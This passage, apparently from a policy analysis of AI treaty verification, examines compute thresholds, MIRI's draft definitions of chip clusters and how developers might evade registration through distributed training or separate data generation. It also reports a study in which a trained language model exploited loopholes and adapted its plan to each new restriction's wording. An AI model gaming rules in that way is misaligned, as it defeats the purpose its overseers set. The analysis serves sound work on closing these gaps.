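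If examining one model took ten people a month, 30 models would require 25 person-years and 200 would require about 167. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would therefore require a lot of work by 2030 even if nobody lowered it. A strict rule on modifications would add to that work. If each of 30 covered models had ten modified versions that counted as new, regulators would have 330 models to examine.

Overworked inspectors and analysts would probably miss more violations. In the earlier calculation, six layers that each missed 30 per cent of violations outside a 5 per cent gap had a joint miss rate of 5.07 per cent. If a lower threshold cut the gap to 3 per cent but the extra work raised each layer's miss rate to 50 per cent, the joint rate would still fall, to about 4.5 per cent. If each layer missed 60 per cent, the joint rate would rise to about 7.5 per cent, and the broader definition would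 have made the regime worse.

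## Which facilities must be declared

Rules on training and models rely on evidence from monitoring equipment, and most proposed agreements would put that equipment only at sites where owners must register their chips. The definition of a declared facility therefore determines where much of the evidence would come from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with a definition precise enough to test. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty is meant for a coalition led by the United States and China, but no government has adopted it.

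### Limits on training and limits on chips

| Limit in the draft | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP in a training run | Above this, the developer must report the run, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors and accept monitoring |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | The agreement bans anything larger |
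| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP in a training run | The agreement bans anything larger |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared facility and accept monitoring |

These limits are far below the amount of computation developers currently use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the Strict Threshold allows. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the drafters chose low figures as a precaution because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need.

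Under the draft, operations on numbers of different lengths are counted by whichever method gives the higher total. But the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so a developer that used an older model to write training texts could probably leave that computation out of its total.

The limit on unregistered clusters helps enforce the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 operations and 730 days to reach the ban at 10^24. In 2025 the chips would have cost about $500,000. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the limit would affect very few private individuals.

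The two-year figure assumes that the cluster works alone. If several clusters shared a training run, they could finish much sooner, so the definition has to specify when separate groups of chips count as one. The draft adds chips together if they meet any of three conditions:

- they share a physical site;
- the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second;
- a network connects them so that they can perform workloads together.

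The drafters chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower than the links between AI machines. Read literally, though, the wording adds up the bandwidth between all the hosts in a set, so 30 office computers with one-gigabit connections might exceed the limit. The drafters' comparison with a single internet connection suggests they did not intend this.

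The draft also expresses the 16-chip limit in two technical units. It takes the speed of an H100 as 990 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers:

16 chips × 990 TFLOP/s = 15,840 TFLOP/s

In total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules, that is:

15,840 × 16 bits = 253,440 TPP

A single H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, which is also 15,840. The figures match only because the chip count and the bit length both happen to be 16. A drafter who attached the wrong unit to 15,840 would lower the limit from 16 chips to one.

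### Forbidden but not registered

MIRI's April 2026 post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* described a gap in this definition. A colleague of the drafters had simulated distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work on the same model over a network. The simulation indicated that a developer could train powerful models on groups that were each too small to require registration. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) had already listed "compute structuring" among the risks of dispersed training. In banking, structuring means dividing a sum into deposits small enough to escape a reporting rule.

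According to the post, the draft already prohibited this conduct, because it counts any chips networked to work together as one cluster. But "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". If inspectors found one small site, its operator could deny that it was part of anything larger.

An inspector can check two of the three conditions on site, by seeing whether chips share a building and measuring the capacity of their connections. The third condition, whether the chips work with chips elsewhere, is harder to check because it depends on how the owner uses them, which a visit to one room may not reveal.

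The registry would list such a network only if the owner admitted that its sites worked together. Officials comparing the registry with sales records might find only small groups of chips that people could lawfully keep at home or in an office. Inspectors visiting one of the sites would find a permitted number of chips and would need other evidence to connect them to the rest of the network.

The draft provides for cameras, power and network measurements, and workload declarations only at declared clusters, so monitoring of the chips themselves would never begin at an undeclared one. The monitoring equipment might well detect a training run if installed there.

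The developer that generated its training data separately had monitors on all its clusters but broke no rule. MIRI's draft prohibits the distributed training run but provides no monitors to observe it. This difference matters for the layers that do not depend on registration, because an engineer who revealed the network would be reporting a violation, and a foreign government with the same information could demand enforcement. The draft also protects people who report "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction", so an engineer would not have to show that the conduct met a technical definition.

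### Adding memory to the definition

The amendment of April 2026 kept the limit at 16 H100-equivalents but applied it to memory as well as speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory:

16 chips × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

A cluster with more memory than this now needs registration even if its chips are slow. Memory matters because the chips must store the model and the intermediate results of its training. If a chip had the speed of an H100 and twice the memory, an owner could have kept 16 of them unregistered under the old wording. Under the new wording, the ninth chip would bring the total to 1,440 GB and trigger registration.

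Scher and colleagues considered memory in 2025 but judged that it mattered less than speed. This was a reasonable judgement about what to measure, but a more detailed study later changed it. The case differs from those in which drafters overlook a whole activity.

MIRI estimates that under the amendment, secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. Every additional site needs premises, equipment and maintenance, which gives investigators more to find. But the estimate extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, and the post's claim that the change closes the loophole is too strong. The condition about joint work is as hard to check as before.

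The full study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting alongside limits on the memory and speed of clusters. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers is also more cautious than the April post. It describes the costs of evading registration as "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for developers with a strong incentive, and concludes that these costs would not prevent evasion.

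The April post itself relies on three checks outside the definition:

- **Chip consolidation.** When the agreement starts, governments would locate most existing AI chips, leaving few for anyone to hide.
- **Whistleblowers.** A large network would need many technicians to install and maintain it, and any of them might report it.
- **Challenge inspections.** Inspectors could visit sites at random or on suspicion, and might find evidence at one site that led to the others.

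The inspections look weaker in the draft treaty than in the post. The 2025 text allows them at suspected sites on "credible information", which does not obviously include random visits, and limits them to 20 a year in each country. They also require consensus in the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

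MIRI could amend the definition easily because the treaty was only a draft. If the treaty were in force, the head of its technical body could change the size of covered clusters immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The parties might disagree about whether adding memory changed the "size" of a cluster or introduced a new test.

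An amendment would need to change the limit everywhere it appears. In the 2025 text, Article II defines a covered cluster, but Article V repeats the limit in terms of capacity alone and lets chips below that capacity remain unmonitored. If drafters changed only Article II, the owner of a slow cluster with a lot of memory could claim an exemption under Article V.

### Counting chips by owner

Baker and colleagues group chips differently. They call a cluster "large-scale" if a single entity controls it and it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if those chips are in many places. They leave the exact number to policymakers. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that "thousands" means at least 2,000 and that MIRI's bandwidth condition refers to individual connections.

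| Arrangement | Large-scale under Baker and colleagues' definition? | Covered under MIRI's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A company with 5,000 H100s in one building | Yes | Yes |
| A company with 100 H100s in one building | No | Yes |
| A retailer with one H100 in each of 5,000 shops, all working separately | Yes | No |
| Many independent owners whose small clusters train one model together | No, unless one entity controls them | Yes, but someone has to discover the joint work |

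Counting chips by owner would make it harder for a company to deny that its sites belonged together. Investigators could establish ownership from contracts and accounts without knowing what the chips were doing. But the rule would also cover a retailer whose chips pose little danger, and it could miss a group of companies that cooperated without common control.

An agreement could use both approaches and require registration if either applied. The developer mentioned at the start, which spread its work over sites of 900 H100-equivalents, would then have to register. Each site exceeds MIRI's limit many times over, and three of them under one owner would together exceed 2,000 H100-equivalents.

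A rule based on ownership still needs a way to find the chips. Baker and colleagues regard a registry of individual chips as helpful but not strictly necessary, since owners could declare their totals instead. A total might be enough for a company with a few large data centres, but without a list of chips, inspectors would have great difficulty checking the total for a company with hundreds of small sites.

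### What a safety margin can do

Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each subgoal, which deals with violations split between categories. Suppose the overall limit is 10^25 operations and each category has the same limit. A developer could hide 9 × 10^24 operations on its declared clusters and another 9 × 10^24 on secret ones. The total would be 1.8 × 10^25, although neither part would exceed its limit. If each category had a limit of 5 × 10^24, hidden operations that stayed within both limits could not total more than 10^25.

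The method works because the number of categories is fixed. Even if the work were divided among all four subgoals, a limit of 2.5 × 10^24 on each would keep the total below 10^25.

Limiting the size of each unmonitored cluster does not limit the number of sites. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. That would double the number of sites needed for a given amount of unregistered computing power, but it would not limit the total. Limiting the total requires a rule that counts the combined computing power of separate sites, or a cap on all the unregistered chips in a country.

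A useful cap would have to be very low. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s running together at half their peak speed would reach the Strict Threshold in about 12 days. Chips at scattered sites would work less efficiently, but a cap in the thousands would still leave little margin.

### The cost of a low limit

Lower thresholds cover more of the activity that worries drafters, but they require governments to find much smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, argues that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the threshold falls.

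The paper uses data from Epoch AI on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to their owners, but had identified the facilities housing only about 3 million, or 15 per cent. Many of the other 17 million belonged to known companies. Epoch AI had looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources, so a government could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, more than 60,000 times MIRI's limit for one cluster.

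Physical detection also gets harder at smaller scales. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A facility with 100 can fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the same ratio of power to chips, a facility at MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would need about 0.016 megawatts.

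Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that deliberate concealment could hide larger ones. MIRI itself concedes that a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

The draft's timetable reflects this difficulty. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. An appendix sets targets for finding clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the rest. A government that followed the appendix could miss the treaty's legal deadline by more than a year and a half.

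A low limit can be useful even if inspectors rarely find small sites. Under MIRI's draft, an undeclared cluster of 100 chips is itself a violation, so inspectors who find one do not have to prove what its owner was training. If the limit were 1,000, the same discovery might not prove a violation. With a low limit, however, governments could not confirm one another's compliance, and a state that complied might suspect that its rival had not.

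Better training methods would increase the pressure to lower the limit. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly saving in computation. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three years to keep the same protection. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, including distributed methods that would work outside monitored facilities.

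### Tracking every chip

If governments knew the location of every AI chip, they would not need to recognise a small data centre from the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking much less sensitive to the threshold. A few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. They would still have to find the chips already in circulation, but those chips would matter less as they aged.

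Such a system needs a definition of an AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI, and leave open whether consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors could also be used in violations. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations" and include other hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for them. They leave the precise wording to an annex and acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others.

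They measure clusters by total computing capacity, whatever the manufacturer calls the chips. This avoids some arguments about labels but can cover harmless equipment. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A gaming venue with 200 computers would therefore exceed the limit, with the equivalent of 20 to 67 H100s in one building.

Measuring the total does not help an official at a factory decide whether to track an individual chip. Each possible test has its own gap or cost:

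- A test based on the designer's purpose would let a manufacturer argue that a chip was mainly for graphics.
- A test based on speed or memory would give manufacturers a reason to design products just below the limit, as Nvidia did under the export rules.
- A test based on whether anyone could use the chip for AI would cover a large share of ordinary computers.

The draft asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, and its notes apply this to sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so it does not track every chip. Scher and colleagues decided against formally registering all "loose" chips because they expected few to remain after governments had registered the clusters. Given Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, that expectation looks optimistic, at least until governments have traced many more chips to their locations.

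Defining a chip is probably still easier than defining a cluster. Owners can connect or separate machines in a day, often without leaving a visible sign, whereas a chip's speed and memory are largely fixed when it leaves the factory. Inspectors at the few plants that make advanced chips could examine a new product before it went on sale, and ask for a change to the definition if the product came close to the limit. They could do less about consumer chips that people already own, especially if new training methods made those chips more useful.

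## What has been tried to find and close shared gaps

To guard against a shared definitional gap, drafters can give the layers different definitions, add a purpose clause to the numerical rule, search the text for gaps before it takes effect, or make the text easy to amend. Nobody has tried any of these on a working AI verification regime, so the evidence comes from software engineering, tax and benefit law, and arms control.

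### Different definitions for different layers

The software engineer C. V. Ramamoorthy and his colleagues began a project with two independent specifications in a formal language. They used mathematical methods to check that the two were consistent, and repaired the faults they found before anyone wrote a program. Knight and Leveson, who describe the project, note that when the two finished programs agreed on a test, Ramamoorthy's team assumed that both were right, so they could have missed an error common to both.

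Two teams could likewise each write a definition of reportable training compute, then look for projects that only one definition covers. They would still miss any project that both definitions leave out. They would also have to choose between merging the definitions and keeping both. Merging them would give every layer the same improved definition, with a smaller gap. Keeping both would add the protection of a second definition, which cut the joint miss rate from about 5 to 1.3 per cent in the earlier calculation.

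Bishop doubts the value of diverse specifications for routine use because two specifications may not be equivalent. In a control system, programs that follow different requirements can give conflicting commands when nothing is wrong. In verification, however, the definitions have to differ, because equivalent definitions leave out the same activities. Some of the differences will cause false alarms.

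Suppose that companies run 1,000 lawful projects a year, and that one definition wrongly flags 1 per cent of them and another flags a different 3 per cent. If either flag starts an inquiry, the two definitions will produce 40 false alarms a year. MIRI's draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Engineers have dealt with this problem by choosing a safe but limited response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its two programs differ. Similarly, a developer could have to explain its project when the definitions disagree, but the disagreement would not count as proof of a violation.

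Casper and colleagues propose separate triggers for cost and computation, with a rule applying if either is reached. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, whereas data written by people is expensive but takes almost none. A developer could adjust the mix of the two to stay below one trigger, but would find it harder to stay below both. Each measure can also compensate for errors in the other. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much computation they took, but an auditor can check the bill.

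The protection depends on how drafters define cost. In the earlier example, a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and used another 6 × 10^24 to generate the training texts. At the European Commission's speed for an H100 and an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the project would cost about $15.7 million, of which training would account for about $9 million. A threshold of $11 million, roughly the price of 10^25 operations, would cover the project if "cost" included everything the developer spent on it. If it included only training, and "training" had the same meaning as in the compute rule, the developer would stay below both thresholds. Similarly, Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, so a standard would need to specify whether data bought from human writers counts.

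### A purpose clause beside the numerical rule

Bishop prefers diversity at a higher level, with protective systems that work in different ways, because this gives some defence against a mistake in the requirements. A purpose clause does something similar because it sets a different test from the numerical rule.

Tax law has used such clauses for decades. A general anti-avoidance rule lets the authorities cancel a tax advantage that fits the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. Canada has had one since 1988. In 2005 its Supreme Court held that taxpayers should get the benefit of the doubt when abuse is unclear, and in 2024 Parliament strengthened the rule and added a penalty. Britain adopted its rule in 2013 and set up an independent panel to advise on whether a scheme was a reasonable course of action. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, supported the tax authority in a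 case about a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion. These clauses can cover schemes that their drafters did not list, but they work slowly and rely on trusted judges or advisers.

They also deter people only if somebody is likely to check. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, explain that many American tax strategies have enough legal basis to avoid penalties but would fail in court. Taxpayers use these strategies hoping they won't be audited.

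Legal theorists distinguish rules, which define in advance what is forbidden, from standards, which leave part of that judgement until after the act. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. Rules therefore suit frequent conduct, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. Because only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, governments could judge the largest AI projects individually.

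Chips cannot make that judgement. In Germany, for example, hospitals may perform certain procedures only if they expect to reach a minimum number a year, and insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, examined four years of insurers' decisions. Among hospital sites below the threshold, the share still allowed to perform the procedures rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A program can compare the number of operations with the threshold, but Bae concludes that nobody can encode the insurers' judgement about doubts.

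Chip certificates and zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit, because both need a test that a machine can run. AI systems could read a company's documents and advise an inspector on the company's motives, but a person would still have to take responsibility for the conclusion. Therefore, only inspectors, staff and intelligence services can use a purpose clause, and only if their mandate allows it. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe would need to be widened to allow disclosures about work that appears to defeat the agreement's purpose.

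The wording of the clause also matters. If it forbids arranging work mainly to keep a model below the threshold, the developer that generated its training data separately could reply that synthetic data is a normal way to improve a model. An internal memo about staying under 10^25 would contradict that reply and would be evidence of a violation, which it would not be under the numerical rule alone. A clause based on effect would not need the memo, but somebody would have to measure how capable the model was.

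Rival governments may also refuse to trust each other's judgement of purpose. A taxpayer can appeal to a court, but no court could impose its interpretation on both the United States and China. The parties could instead use the clause to require explanations and reserve penalties for breaches of the numerical rule. This would be weaker than a tax rule, but it would still let a government raise the matter as a question of compliance.

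### Writing the law as code

Turning a law into a program forces someone to decide what happens in each case, which can expose problems before the law takes effect. Catala is a programming language designed for this work. Its programs follow the structure of many legal texts, which state a general rule and then add exceptions in later articles.

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) used Catala to encode the French rules on family benefits, which are spread over 27 articles and several executive orders. Their results matched the official online calculator, but the calculator did not cover children in the care of social services. So they read its source code, part of the OpenFisca project, and found that it wrongly ignored a legal exception to the income cap for families with one child in overseas territories.

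Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024) built CUTECat, a tool that searches Catala programs for cases in which two exceptions conflict or no rule applies. They planted errors in 20 copies of a program for French housing benefits, and the tool found all 20, in about half a second on average. It then generated 186,390 test cases for the full rules on rented housing in less than seven hours and found one real conflict, over tenants who share a single rented bedroom. Another researcher had already found this conflict by hand, but the authorities thought the case unlikely and never said which rule should apply.

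This kind of search would probably not have found the gap in the AI agreement, because excluding data generation neither created a conflict nor left a case without an answer. To find a gap like that, drafters have to compare the program's answers with the ones they wanted.

Programmers can also add their own gaps. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, another study of French housing benefits, identifies imprecision, simplification and the hiding of some cases as choices that developers make without noticing.

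Comparing several encodings of the same text can expose such choices. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine AI models to turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. A solver then listed the cases on which each pair of trees disagreed. Among pairs with enough in common for a useful comparison, about half disagreed on at least one case. Eight models split four to four over whether the AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for the police, a question on which legal commentators also disagree. As in the software experiments, the comparison could not reveal a shared mistake, in this case one that two models made about a directive on consumer contracts.

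Software requirements give similar results. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested 64 requirements for a dialysis machine by producing five formal versions of each, and flagged 12 requirements as ambiguous because their versions disagreed. Two of the 12 set limits for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200.

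Asking a model to audit the text directly has different weaknesses. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), on Greek legislation, predicts that the model will raise false alarms over standard legal phrases and delayed start dates, and that it will miss circular references between two documents. Missing those references would be a problem for a treaty with long technical annexes.

Testers may also share the programmer's reading of the law. Bae avoided this by comparing his code for South Korea's definition of a small or medium enterprise with 10,901 annual disclosures by listed companies. On one contested provision, the disclosures matched his reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the choice of reading changed the result. This supports his reading but does not settle the question. A new AI agreement would have no such records. Its drafters could instead apply the text to past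 AI projects and compare the results with the judgement of officials who had not seen the text.

### Using AI to look for loopholes

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, encoded a selection of tax and company laws, then had a program try many plans for organising a multinational company. They compared plans with the same economic activity, so large differences in profit after tax suggested a loophole. The most profitable group of plans relied on two provisions of Dutch law used in a known scheme, the Dutch Sandwich. Fratrič and colleagues had chosen that scheme as their illustration, so the result does not show that the method can find an unknown one.

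Drafters of an AI agreement could borrow the idea by listing different ways to make the same model and comparing their reportable totals. In the earlier example, moving data generation into a separate job cut the total by more than 40%. A difference that large would be worth investigating before anyone signed.

Language models can search legal text without first translating it into code. Blair-Stanek and colleagues took 36 known American tax strategies, gave two models the relevant law and the taxpayer's goals, and asked for a plan. An expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable plan in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven. One of o1-preview's plans appeared to be new. It used a shared trust fund to give a taxpayer most of the loss from a pair of opposite investments and little of the matching gain.

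The models were worse at recognising plans that would fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that the strategy could not work, and three newer models still said that between 12 and 20 of the 36 altered versions would work. Experts would have to weed out these false alarms, and many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

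In June 2026, Liu, Mou and colleagues reported a larger test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They reconstructed 32 real sets of rules as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model to get the highest score under each set, without asking it to look for loopholes. On average, its strategies matched 61 per cent of the historical repairs. Four other models matched between 46 and 52 per cent.

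The 61 per cent figure may exaggerate how well the method would work on a new agreement. The real loopholes were public, and the model may have read about them in its original training. Sampling many answers from the model before Liu and colleagues trained it further matched 54 per cent of these loopholes. They also tested 20 invented sets of rules with planted loopholes. Their method found 52 per cent of those, about the same as a search that used only prompts. When they rewrote these rules for fictional worlds, plain sampling found 61 per cent and the trained model found 52 per cent.

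Even a search that finds most gaps may leave one for a Prover to use. If a draft had ten gaps and a search had an independent 61 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten would be about 0.7 per cent. The same tools would help a Prover search for gaps, but a government with capable AI developers could do that anyway. Drafters have an advantage because they can change the text before signature. After that, they may have to persuade a party that is already using a gap to give it up.

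### Changing the definition quickly

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends that any threshold on training compute include a way to update it. It cites an estimate that better methods have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. The table shows how far a fixed threshold would fall behind at that rate during delays of different lengths.

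| Procedure | Example | Time | Reduction in the computation needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultative commission | Definition of a missile-defence test | More than three years | More than 16-fold |
| Change to a treaty's list | Addition of the Novichok agents | 27 months | 8-fold |
| New rule from a national agency | US chip controls of 2023 | About 11 months | 2.3-fold |
| Scheduled review | Proposal by Casper and colleagues | Three to six months | 1.3- to 1.6-fold |

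The first example is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 created for private talks between American and Soviet officials. The treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. In 1975 the United States complained that the Soviet Union had used an air-defence radar during missile tests. The activity soon stopped, but the governments did not agree on a definition until November 1978. A commission can therefore change a party's behaviour well before it settles a definition.

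Delegated powers can be faster. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. By April 2026, 20 months after the Act came into force, the threshold had not changed. With scheduled updates, nobody has to decide that a change is due. The US tax authority publishes new amounts every autumn for the following year. Bae found that using the previous year's law would change the tax on half of a sample of returns by at least 1 per cent.

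Both procedures are better suited to changing a number than to adding a missing activity. If an AI agreement lowered its threshold to 7 × 10^24 but still excluded data generation, the developer could move more of its work into generating data. Legislatures can make broader changes, but may take far longer. In the United States, the Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984 let makers of brand-name drugs delay a cheaper rival with several successive 30-month stays, and Congress did not limit them to one stay until 2003.

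Amending rules quickly also helps little if each amendment forbids only the latest exploit. Liu and colleagues added a new restriction whenever their model exploited a loophole. In longer runs, the model often kept the same underlying method and adapted its plan to the restriction's wording. They recommend repairs that address the mechanism behind the exploit.

Governments may hesitate to join an agreement that others can quickly make stricter. Limits on how far a number may move, or temporary changes like those in MIRI's draft, would reduce that risk. The parties would also need a rule for projects already under way. When South Korea changed its test for small and medium enterprises in 2015, it let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status until March 2018. When Bae added this one provision to his code, agreement with the companies' disclosures rose from 83–86 per cent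 to 89–90 per cent.

### Two definitions across six layers

An agreement could combine several of these repairs by using one definition for machines and another for people. On-chip features, network taps and analog sensors would count the operations that adjust a model's weights, and exceeding 10^25 would be a violation. Whistleblowers, interviewers and intelligence services would apply an effect test, which would cover any project that produces a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 counted operations when the agreement took effect, however the developer divided the work. A report under the effect test would start a consultation, and the developer would have to show that its model was less capable.

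| Project | Three technical layers, using the count | Three personnel layers, using the effect test |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 1.4 × 10^25 operations declared as 8 × 10^24 | Can detect it | Can detect it |
| Training data generated in a separate job | Record the job but do not count it | Staff can report why the job ran |
| A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, then 2 × 10^24 more by an unrelated company | Neither company exceeds the limit | The second company's staff can report what the finished model can do |
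| A run spread over many unregistered sites | Have no equipment there | Technicians or intelligence services may reveal it |
| A better method that needs only 2 × 10^24 operations | Total is below the limit | Covered, but perhaps only after somebody tests the model |
| Very heavy use of a weaker model to solve one dangerous problem | Not training | Not covered, because nobody has made a more capable model |

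The effect test catches the separate data generation that all six layers missed when they used only the count. Both definitions still miss heavy inference, and a Prover that knew this could run it undetected. A third provision could cover large inference jobs, but it would also cover many ordinary commercial services.

Much also depends on how well the personnel layers work. If each independently misses 30 per cent of projects, as assumed earlier, a project that only the effect test covers has a 2.7 per cent chance of escaping all three. If each misses 70 per cent, which is plausible for a small and loyal team, the chance rises to 34 per cent.

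The technical layers could help with these projects even though they apply a different definition. In the data-generation case, an interviewer could use their records to ask the engineers about a specific job. The agreement would have to give interviewers those records and let them ask about work that the count excludes.
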